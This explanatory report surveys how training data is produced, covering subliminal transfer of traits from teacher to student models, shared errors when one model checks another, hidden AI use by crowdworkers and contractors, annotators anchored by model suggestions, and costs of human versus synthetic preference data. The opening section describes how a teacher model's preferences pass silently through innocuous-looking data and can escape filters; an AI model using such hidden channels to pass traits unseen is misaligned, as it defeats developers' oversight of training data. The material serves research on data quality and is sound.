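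In a model that started out differently, the liking for wolves might depend on a − b. The same training would leave a − b at 0, so the liking would not pass on. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect did not appear between models that had started out differently, which fits this account.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that strong transfer is much less likely, but still possible, when the teacher and student don't start from the same model. They repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small models from the Pythia family and looked for students that liked the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student had the same starting model, 97 percent of students passed this test, and their typical increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters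 and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent passed, with a typical increase of 0.8 points, though the largest increase was 61.1 points.

How the numbers carry the preference seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number appeared. Three Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, but four models from another family showed only 5 to 36 percent. A filter designed around one model's signals could therefore miss another's.

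Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained a whole model, but their model was much smaller.

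The effect in Nief and colleagues' study also depended on the prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as training, which called the model Qwen. The figure was 19.9 percent with an instruction that called it ChatGPT, and 12.9 percent with no instruction. This makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in a product whose instructions keep changing. But a developer who tests a student under only one instruction could miss a preference that appears under another.

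Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in on-policy distillation, a method that developers use in practice. The student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is easier to explain than the number experiment, because the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions one. In a related test, removing animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when teacher and student had the same starting model.

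Other experiments suggest that a trait can spread beyond one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, traits that reached the first student faded only slowly as each student taught the next. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may acquire a related trait as well as the teacher's own. Tang and colleagues tested mainly preferences for animals in models with 160 million parameters, so their figures are a poor guide to how strongly a more serious trait would pass between large commercial models. The risk is easiest to imagine when a company uses a model to write training data for another version built on the same base.

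### When two models make the same mistake

Developers often have one model check another's answers. This works best when the two make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
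|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and people would probably choose it too. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. But some pairs agreed unusually often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

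Using a checker from another company helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even when they came from different companies. The study covers models available by early 2025. If the pattern has continued, today's much stronger models make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

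To illustrate how much this weakens a check, suppose that a writer and a checker each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly (an invented figure), and that the developer keeps an item only if their answers match.

- If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those. About 1.3 percent of all questions get through with a wrong answer, so the check catches 93 percent of the writer's mistakes.
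- If the same hard questions defeat both, they might both be wrong on 12 percent. If they then agree 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, 7.2 percent of all questions get through with a wrong answer. The check catches only 64 percent of the writer's mistakes.

Wrong answers make up about 2 percent of the kept items in the first case and 9 percent in the second. The remaining mistakes are also ones that both models accept as correct, so running the same check again won't remove them. Adding a third similar model would help little, as would adding another crowdworker who shares the others' misconception.

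Shared mistakes also skew the scores a model gives when it judges other models. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the answer key for the rest. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The grades a strong teacher gives a weaker student are therefore likely to be too generous, especially if both come from the same company.

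Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this error for each combination of judge and model, using questions with known answers. Those answers have to come from a source that doesn't share the models' mistakes, such as an expert working independently.

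## Human data made with machine help, declared and undeclared

A developer can pay people to catch the mistakes that models share, but this works only if those people don't ask a model for the answer. Some crowdworkers and experts secretly do ask one. Others openly work from a model's suggestions because their employer hopes this will save time. Either way, data that the developer counts as human partly reflects a model's judgement, and the usual quality checks can make it look better than it is.

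### How many workers ask a chatbot

The first widely quoted estimate came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a small study in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a small model to tell human summaries from machine ones, using summaries that people had written for a similar task in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the study. They then ran the model on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It classed 21 as machine-written with a cut-off of 50 percent probability, and 15 with a cut-off of 98 percent.

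That gives a range of 33 to 46 percent, which Velutharambath and colleagues quote as 30 to 40 percent. The sample is so small that the true figure could be from about 20 to 61 percent. The keystrokes the researchers recorded also supported the classifier. With the stricter cut-off, it labelled all five summaries that involved no pasting as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labelled 10 as machine-written.

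In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the test with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated the prevalence of language model use at 33 to 35 percent (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They had chosen summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a model, so these estimates are probably a poor guide to quicker tasks.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a survey of Prolific participants in which 34 percent said they had used a model at least once to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than 10 percent used it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many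 also used AI when the instructions were unclear, which an organiser can fix.

The best evidence on how much data is affected comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies those workers had completed. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68 percent had used it to help with a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions. The workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so someone who used ChatGPT for a single submission counts towards the 68 percent but barely affects the 1 percent. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, and the share of submissions that were assisted showed no detectable rise in more than three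 years.

The true rate for these workers could be higher, because three quarters of those who donated their histories used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers couldn't see those chats. But people who rarely use ChatGPT probably need its help with studies less often, so the rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower.

Suspected model use also differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8 percent of the Prolific participants of using a model, and 84 percent of those on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 41 percent of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

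| Study | Platform | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first test | Mechanical Turk | Summaries of medical abstracts | 33–46 percent |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, repeat | Prolific | Summaries of medical abstracts | 33–35 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | People who said they had ever used a model for open-ended questions | 34 percent |
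| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | People suspected in one short survey | 8 percent |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | People suspected in one short survey | 84 percent |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Submissions of all kinds by regular ChatGPT users | 1 percent |

A developer can therefore expect a lot of machine text in written answers bought on Mechanical Turk, and much less in a mix of tasks bought on Prolific.

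### Why it is hard to tell

Of the 100 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using a model. This isn't an estimate of how many answers were machine-written, since one suspicious answer is enough for a researcher to say yes. Researchers who were worried about the problem were also more likely to take part. Others may have had the problem without noticing it. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents, some of whom had never collected such text, said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

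The 44 mostly relied on their own judgement, and only five used automatic detectors. The two most common clues, each mentioned by 28, were a writing style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work. Others noticed that several workers had sent in very similar answers, or that the text contained formatting marks that people rarely type.

Speed is a poor clue to whether someone used a model. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the people suspected of using one took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Style is a better clue but still unreliable. Two raters read the answers and judged which participants had used a model. They cleared 11 people who had admitted using AI or had a suspicious record of copying and pasting, and suspected six who had made no such admission and had no such record. The researchers couldn't confirm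 what anyone had actually done, so we don't know whether the raters were right about these 17 people.

Automatic detectors have a similar problem. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave the detector GPTZero ten summaries written by ChatGPT, it flagged six. Their own classifier was right at least 97 percent of the time in tests, but they could only build it because they had human answers to the same task from before ChatGPT, which a developer with a new task doesn't have. Detectors also get much worse when someone rewords the text or when a model polishes a person's draft. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes a method that flags irrelevant and low-quality answers along with machine-written ones, so it helps with cleaning data but not with deciding who used AI.

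When few workers use AI, many of the answers that even a good detector flags are human-written. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If 40 percent of 10,000 answers are machine-written, it flags 3,600 correctly and 300 wrongly, so about 8 percent of the flagged answers are human. If only 1 percent are machine-written, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85 percent of the flagged answers are human. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, which makes sense when a few people submit most of the machine-assisted answers.

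Odd questions can also help detect AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, most of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". These questions will presumably stop working once enough workers know about them.

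### Asking people to stop

Asking workers not to use AI has some effect. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 28 percent of summaries were machine-written when workers received no such instruction. The estimate fell to 16 percent when the researchers told workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy.

But the restrictions had drawbacks. Workers who were told not to use a model left out more of the abstract's key terms, even among the summaries classed as human. Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk, and 29 percent of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. The people most likely to paste from a chatbot may have been unwilling to do the work properly anyway.

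Workers also risk little by ignoring a ban. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions that clearly prohibited AI.

Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. This matters for preference data because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click, with no writing style to examine.

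Whether machine help damages the data depends on what the developer wanted from people. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, the machine-written summaries kept 40 percent of the key terms, while the human ones kept 31 percent, so a developer who only wanted informative summaries would have gained from using the machine-written ones. But the machine-written summaries were also much more alike, which is a problem for anyone who wanted to know how different people summarise a text. Repeated training on machine-written text can also make a model's own output less varied.

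### Contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects

Contractors whom AI developers rely on for human judgement do the same thing. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of their work.

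Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It did not say in that statement how many people it had removed.

An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable. The reviewers can't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They must judge by the overall pattern and not explain what made them suspicious, since that would help contractors hide their AI use. Contractors say the signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work, which are much the same clues that academic researchers use. Some dismissed contractors could therefore have been innocent, and some AI users have probably gone unnoticed.

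These accounts don't show how much machine-written material reached OpenAI's training data, whether anyone removed it after a dismissal, or whether it made a model worse. The effect would depend on the task. If a contractor uses a capable model to write a factual answer, the answer may be better than the contractor's own. But if a contractor is asked to judge whether ChatGPT's reply is too flattering and has ChatGPT decide, OpenAI gets back the same judgement it was trying to correct.

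A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Checking for AI use wouldn't catch this. Having several people rate each item would limit the damage if most of them were trying.

### Suggestions that pull labels towards the model

Many projects openly give annotators a model's answer and ask them to correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators from Prolific and registered their predictions in advance. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

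One group worked without suggestions. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a plain list, in a list labeled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 with them, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to save time. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra time.

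GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The majority chose 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 had picked when the form didn't show its suggestions, and between 81 and 87 percent when it did, depending on how it presented them. People followed the suggestions even when the form said they came from AI. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19. Someone using the results to plan a vaccination campaign could have drawn quite different conclusions about what persuades people.

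The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the people's labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions. A developer who tests a model against labels that people made with its help will therefore greatly overestimate how well it matches independent human judgement.

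Agreement between annotators is misleading here as well. All five people chose the same GPT-4 theme 8 percent of the time when they worked without suggestions, and 38 percent of the time when the theme was already highlighted. They may have agreed more often just because they had all seen the same suggestion. People with suggestions generally felt they understood the task better, but did no better on the test questions hidden in it.

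The suggestions could still have improved some labels. The themes were open to interpretation, and people working alone agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. The experiment had no answer key from people who knew the communities, so it shows that the labels moved towards the model's suggestions but not whether they became more or less accurate. Specialists might also be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

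### What people miss when they check a model

When a task has a definite right answer, researchers can measure how well people check a machine's work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 Prolific workers ten tables from company reports. A figure above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the worker had to accept it or mark it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those models had made in earlier research.

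| Error in the suggested figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82 percent |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77 percent |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31 percent |

Reviewers were good at comparing two numbers but poor at noticing when a number that did appear in the table was the wrong kind. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them slips and half from misapplying a rule. At these rates, reviewers would leave about 9 slips and 34 or 35 rule errors, so about four fifths of the remaining errors would be rule errors. A model that misapplies a rule is likely to do so again on similar tables, so checking removes most of the scattered errors but leaves most of the systematic ones.

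Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to click. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, presumably to save effort. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others. The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. This change would matter most where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, as with a dangerous dose of medicine.

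People who were sceptical about AI did better than people who liked it, because they missed fewer errors. This may not hold for every project, because Beck and colleagues had attitude scores for fewer than half of the workers, and the model was wrong on four of the seven figures that counted towards the results. Scepticism helps when a model is wrong that often. If it were right 95 percent of the time, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct figures than they gained by catching errors.

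Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. So a developer can't rely on a small payment to make people more careful, or on a few early mistakes to make them wary.

### When the help makes people more accurate

Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without one. The researchers note that correcting a model's labels can be faster than labelling by hand and more accurate than using the model alone. But it is easy to be more accurate than the model alone, since a reviewer only has to fix more labels than they spoil. The researchers also warn that studies reporting high-quality results often measured agreement between annotators, which a shared suggestion can raise even when the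 suggestion is wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing people who had a model's help with people who didn't. In OpenAI's early tests for HealthBench, doctors did better when they edited a model's answers than when they wrote their own.

Having people finish their own analysis before they see a model's output can also reduce its influence. Two members of Velutharambath and colleagues' team and a Qwen model each looked independently for recurring themes in 127 written comments from the team's survey. The researchers combined their own lists into 26 themes and only then searched the model's list for anything missing. They found two themes worth adding, along with many near-duplicates. Because the researchers had already settled on their own themes, the model's list could add to their work without steering it. However, this method saves no human time, which is usually why developers want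 a model's help.

### What the records leave out

Someone who receives a finished dataset can't tell how people made it unless the makers documented it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-research papers published between 2018 and 2025 and recorded which details each paper gave.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4 percent |
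| Annotators' expertise | 86.5 percent |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0 percent |
| Whether the guidelines are available | 34.1 percent |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0 percent |
| Annotators' training | 18.7 percent |

Readers can therefore usually find out whether the annotators were crowdworkers or experts, but seldom whether anyone taught them the task. Annotators may still have been trained when a paper doesn't mention it. The figures are approximate because Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted them from the papers. Its answers matched the researchers' hand-checked answers about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other. The researchers selected papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts, so reporting in other papers may be worse.

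Papers that used people to judge a model's output gave fewer details than papers that created a dataset, even though their main claims often depend on those judgements. Reporting was already improving before a leading group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, and there was no clear jump afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers using models as annotators state the exact model, its version and its prompts. The same information would be useful when a person labels data while seeing a model's suggestions.

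Commercial developers publish less about their annotators than researchers do. In its template for public summaries of training content, the European Commission asks companies whether they trained a model on users' interactions with it or with their other products, and for a general description of those products. It also asks whether they used synthetic data that they made or had made for training, and which models generated it.

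The template has no questions about who labelled the data, what training or instructions they had, or whether they used AI. If a contractor secretly copied an answer from a chatbot, the company wouldn't know and so probably wouldn't report it as synthetic data. The template also has no obvious place for labels that a model suggested and a person approved. A company could describe such labels as human work, and readers of the summary couldn't find out how often the person had changed the model's suggestions.

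## What the same money buys from each source

For $1,000, a developer can buy fewer than 800 human preference judgements or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. The price of a single item is a poor guide to which is the better purchase, though, because someone has to check the items and some of them turn out to be useless. A fairer figure is

cost of a usable item = (cost of making it + cost of checking it) / share accepted.

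In an invented example, a model writes a tax question and its answer for $0.01, an accountant checks each item for $2, and 80 percent pass. Each usable item costs (0.01 + 2) / 0.8, or about $2.51. Free writing by the model would save just over a cent per usable item, while raising the pass rate to 95 percent would save about 40 cents.

Now suppose a person writes each item for $1.30 and the accountant accepts 90 percent of them. Each accepted item costs (1.30 + 2) / 0.9, or about $3.67. The human items cost 130 times as much to write, but only about 1.5 times as much when the accountant's checking is included.

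If the accountant misses mistakes in a tenth of the accepted synthetic items, the cost per correct item rises to $2.79, and the developer doesn't know which items are correct.

Checking can account for most of the cost even when a model does it. In a comparison of human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, Banerjee and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters write conversations that ended in two alternative answers, which cost $15.56 at commercial rates. Having a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, choose the better answer in each pair cost $1,052.67 because it voted 32 times on every pair. Since about 92 percent of the votes went to the same answer on average, far fewer votes would usually have picked the same winner.

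The researchers saved money by filtering the 214,528 conversations with simple rules for length, formatting and repetition before using Qwen to judge the rest. The rules removed about half of the conversations, so judging all of them would have cost roughly twice as much.

### Human and synthetic preferences at the same budget

Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human preference pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair cost them $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. They trained three models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 worth of data from each source. For human data only, they added a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, a judge model compared the trained model's answers with answers that human raters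 had preferred. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars, and then the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. One small model wrote all the synthetic conversations and one judge labelled them, so later examples probably added little new information.

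Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, barely improved with up to $1,000 of data. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen passed their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The researchers tested no budgets in between, so human data could have caught up for Llama and Qwen anywhere in that range.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59 percent with human data and 72 percent with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before this training, and small amounts of human data made it worse.

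| Human summary pairs used to train Qwen | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 percent |
| 230 | $300 | 20 percent |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 percent |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 percent |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52 percent |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 percent |

A few hundred examples may have been enough to disrupt what Qwen could already do but too few to improve the model. Returning it to its original performance took nearly $8,000 of human data.

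The researchers also split $13,000 between the two sources. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 90 percent of the budget on human helpfulness data still leaves about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The researchers therefore spent 95 to 99 percent on human data, but in nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's mixtures won 52 to 56 percent of summary comparisons, less than either source alone.

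This is odd, because a 99 percent split keeps almost all the human examples and adds thousands of synthetic ones. The two sources may teach conflicting habits. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, and those trained on synthetic data averaged 92, but those trained on a mixture averaged only 37.

### Why Reddit votes made the models worse

The human datasets also produced very different results. All three models ended up below their untrained baseline after training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores. Results improved as the budget grew with HelpSteer3, for which annotators used explicit guidelines to compare answers written for an assistant. Results with Anthropic's crowdworker data fell in between, even though the test prompts came from the same collection.

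Votes reward popularity as well as quality, which may partly explain the Reddit result. Banerjee and colleagues suggest two other reasons. A model that imitates the winning forum comments learns to write like a commenter, and the judge compared that writing with proper assistant replies. Models trained on this data also varied more in answer length than any others in the study, which suggests that the data had no consistent pattern for them to follow.

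The researchers had already tried to clean the data. They kept only four question-and-answer forums, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, used one pair of comments per post, and required the higher-scoring comment to have more than twice the other's score. The results were still poor, so the choice of topics was probably not the cause. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the forum style. To do that, annotators would have to compare the same comments under proper guidelines.

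### How far the result can be trusted

The human price of $1.30 is an estimate based on an earlier Anthropic project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. The researchers tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. At small budgets, only a very large error in the estimate would change the result, since 10,000 human pairs would have to cost four cents each to match a $400 synthetic budget. Even chatbot users earned eight cents for labeling their own message with one click. The $1.30 estimate looks low for HelpSteer3, whose items are nearly six times as long as Anthropic's.

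The judge is a bigger worry, because a model, gpt-oss-20b, decided every win, and a model had also chosen the preferred answers in the synthetic data. Training on that data could therefore teach a model to give answers that score well with model judges but not necessarily with people. To test the judge, two of the researchers each labelled the same 50 comparisons per task.

| Who is compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
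|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| The judge and the first researcher | 72 percent | 78 percent |
| The judge and the second researcher | 76 percent | 66 percent |

The judge agreed with each of the two people about as often as the two people agreed with each other. That is reassuring for helpfulness but not for summaries, where the two people's agreement was hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21). The judge's instructions may also have favoured synthetic data for summaries. Before weighing accuracy, the judge had to reject any summary that repeated itself or was longer than the post, and models trained on human data wrote much longer summaries.

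A win rate also doesn't measure whether answers are true. Banerjee and colleagues ran no tests with fixed answers, and Yin and colleagues' model had done less well on such tests than with judges.

The trained models and the model that generated the synthetic data all had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger generating model could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, though it would probably cost more. The study is good evidence that a small team with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data, but much weaker evidence about a large developer, which can afford both sources and wants to improve a model that is already better than those tested.

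### The same sentences labelled by four groups

Banerjee and colleagues got very unequal amounts of data from equal budgets. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) instead kept the amount fixed and varied who labelled it in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Crowdworkers, students, an expert and the model Gemma 3 27B each labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews.

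Annotators had two tasks. In the easier one, they picked a category and a sentiment, so "The pizza was delicious, but the service was terrible" gives positive for food and negative for service. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words being judged, "pizza" and "service". Three crowdworkers or three students labelled each sentence. Gemma labelled each one five times, and the researchers kept the labels that most of its runs agreed on.

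The researchers then trained four models on each group's labels for each task and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table gives the agreement within each group and the average score of the four models, both as F1 from 0 to 100.

| Who labelled | Agreement, easier task | Models' score, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Models' score, harder task |
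|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 | 82.1 | 32 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63 | 82.2 | 51 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97 | 81.8 | 90 | 62.5 |
| One expert | – | 82.7 | – | 65.1 |

On the easier task, who did the labelling made little difference. Gemma's runs agreed almost perfectly, as runs of one model tend to, yet its labels produced the lowest score by a small margin. The students had the lowest agreement because two of them misread the guidelines and marked every category a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Their mistake had little effect, probably because the other students outvoted those two.

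On the harder task, the expert's labels led to a score 8 points higher than the crowdworkers' labels did. Crowdworkers often marked too many words, or split a phrase, such as the name of a dish, into several labels. If three workers each mark a different boundary for the same phrase, no answer has a majority.

Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence, including platform fees. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that Gemma, run on their own hardware, cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, less than a hundredth as much. They estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would have cost about $0.36, so a strong model isn't always much cheaper than a crowd. The students worked for course credit and took several weeks.

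The expert's lead calls for some caution, because the expert was a single doctoral student who had helped curate the original dataset and, when revising its labels, left 93 percent of them unchanged. Across all the models, the researchers report only one statistically significant difference on the harder task, between students and crowdworkers. Gemma's result is also slightly inflated, because Gemma was one of the four models tested. When the tests on Gemma are excluded, its labels and the students' perform about equally well.

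The experiment also didn't test a larger number of cheap labels. For the price of the crowdworkers' labels, Gemma could have labelled well over 100,000 sentences. That might have closed the gap with the expert, unless the gap came from mistakes that Gemma makes every time.

### Combining people and models in a vote

A developer can let people and models vote together instead of choosing one source. Liu and Hou did this with sentences from scientific abstracts. Crowdworkers were right 46.4 percent of the time, the best of 12 small models 81.6 percent, and GPT-4 83.6 percent.

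A plain majority vote of crowdworkers and small models was right 78.1 percent of the time, less often than the best small model alone. The Dawid-Skene method did about the same, at 78.3 percent. The best weighting methods reached 84.0 percent, less than half a percentage point above GPT-4. Paying every source to label every item is a poor use of money when the sources differ this much in quality.

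### Paying people only for the uncertain items

A developer can instead have a model label everything and pay people to look only at the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on Anthropic's crowdworker preferences and on a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
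2. The researchers train a reward model on those choices.
3. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. An isolated mistake tends to sink to the bottom, because it conflicts with what the reward model has learned from the other pairs.
4. A program reverses the choices that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People relabel some of the other doubtful pairs.
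5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy of GPT-4o's. They repeat each human label several times so that GPT-4o's labels don't drown it out. Then they rank the pairs again.

After several rounds, the last reward model relabelled the whole dataset. People had labelled only 6 percent of the Anthropic pairs and 7 percent of the summary pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train a model on each version of the data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO.

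| Labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 percent | 59.2 percent |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5 percent | 59.8 percent |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1 percent | 62.3 percent |
| Human only | 55.7 percent | 60.2 percent |

The same number of human labels helped much more on doubtful pairs than on random ones. Banerjee and colleagues bought human data without directing it at the synthetic data's weak points, which may partly explain why their mixtures did so badly. Targeted labelling even beat full human labelling. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method leaving out some of the noisiest human judgements.

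At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 10,000 pairs by hand would cost $13,000. Having a model label them all and people relabel 600 doubtful ones would cost about $880. Doubtful pairs probably take longer to judge, but even if each cost three times as much to relabel, the total would be about $2,440, plus the computing needed to train several reward models.

The method can miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the more confident answer, the reward model learns the same preference, so the wrong labels look well supported and never reach a person. The reward models also reproduced the human choice in about 90 percent of test pairs, which may be hard to match elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers, by comparison, had agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

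### Deciding which items a person should see

A simpler way to find doubtful items is to use the model's confidence. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends the easiest items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the most uncertain to a person. It sets the two cut-offs using a sample with known answers, so that the overall error rate has a 95 percent chance of staying below 5 percent.

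On five sets of knowledge, maths, logic and programming questions, this cost 46 to 86 percent less than sending every question to people. However, the researchers used a notional price for human work, equal to the price of 32,768 tokens of model output, and assumed that people are always right.

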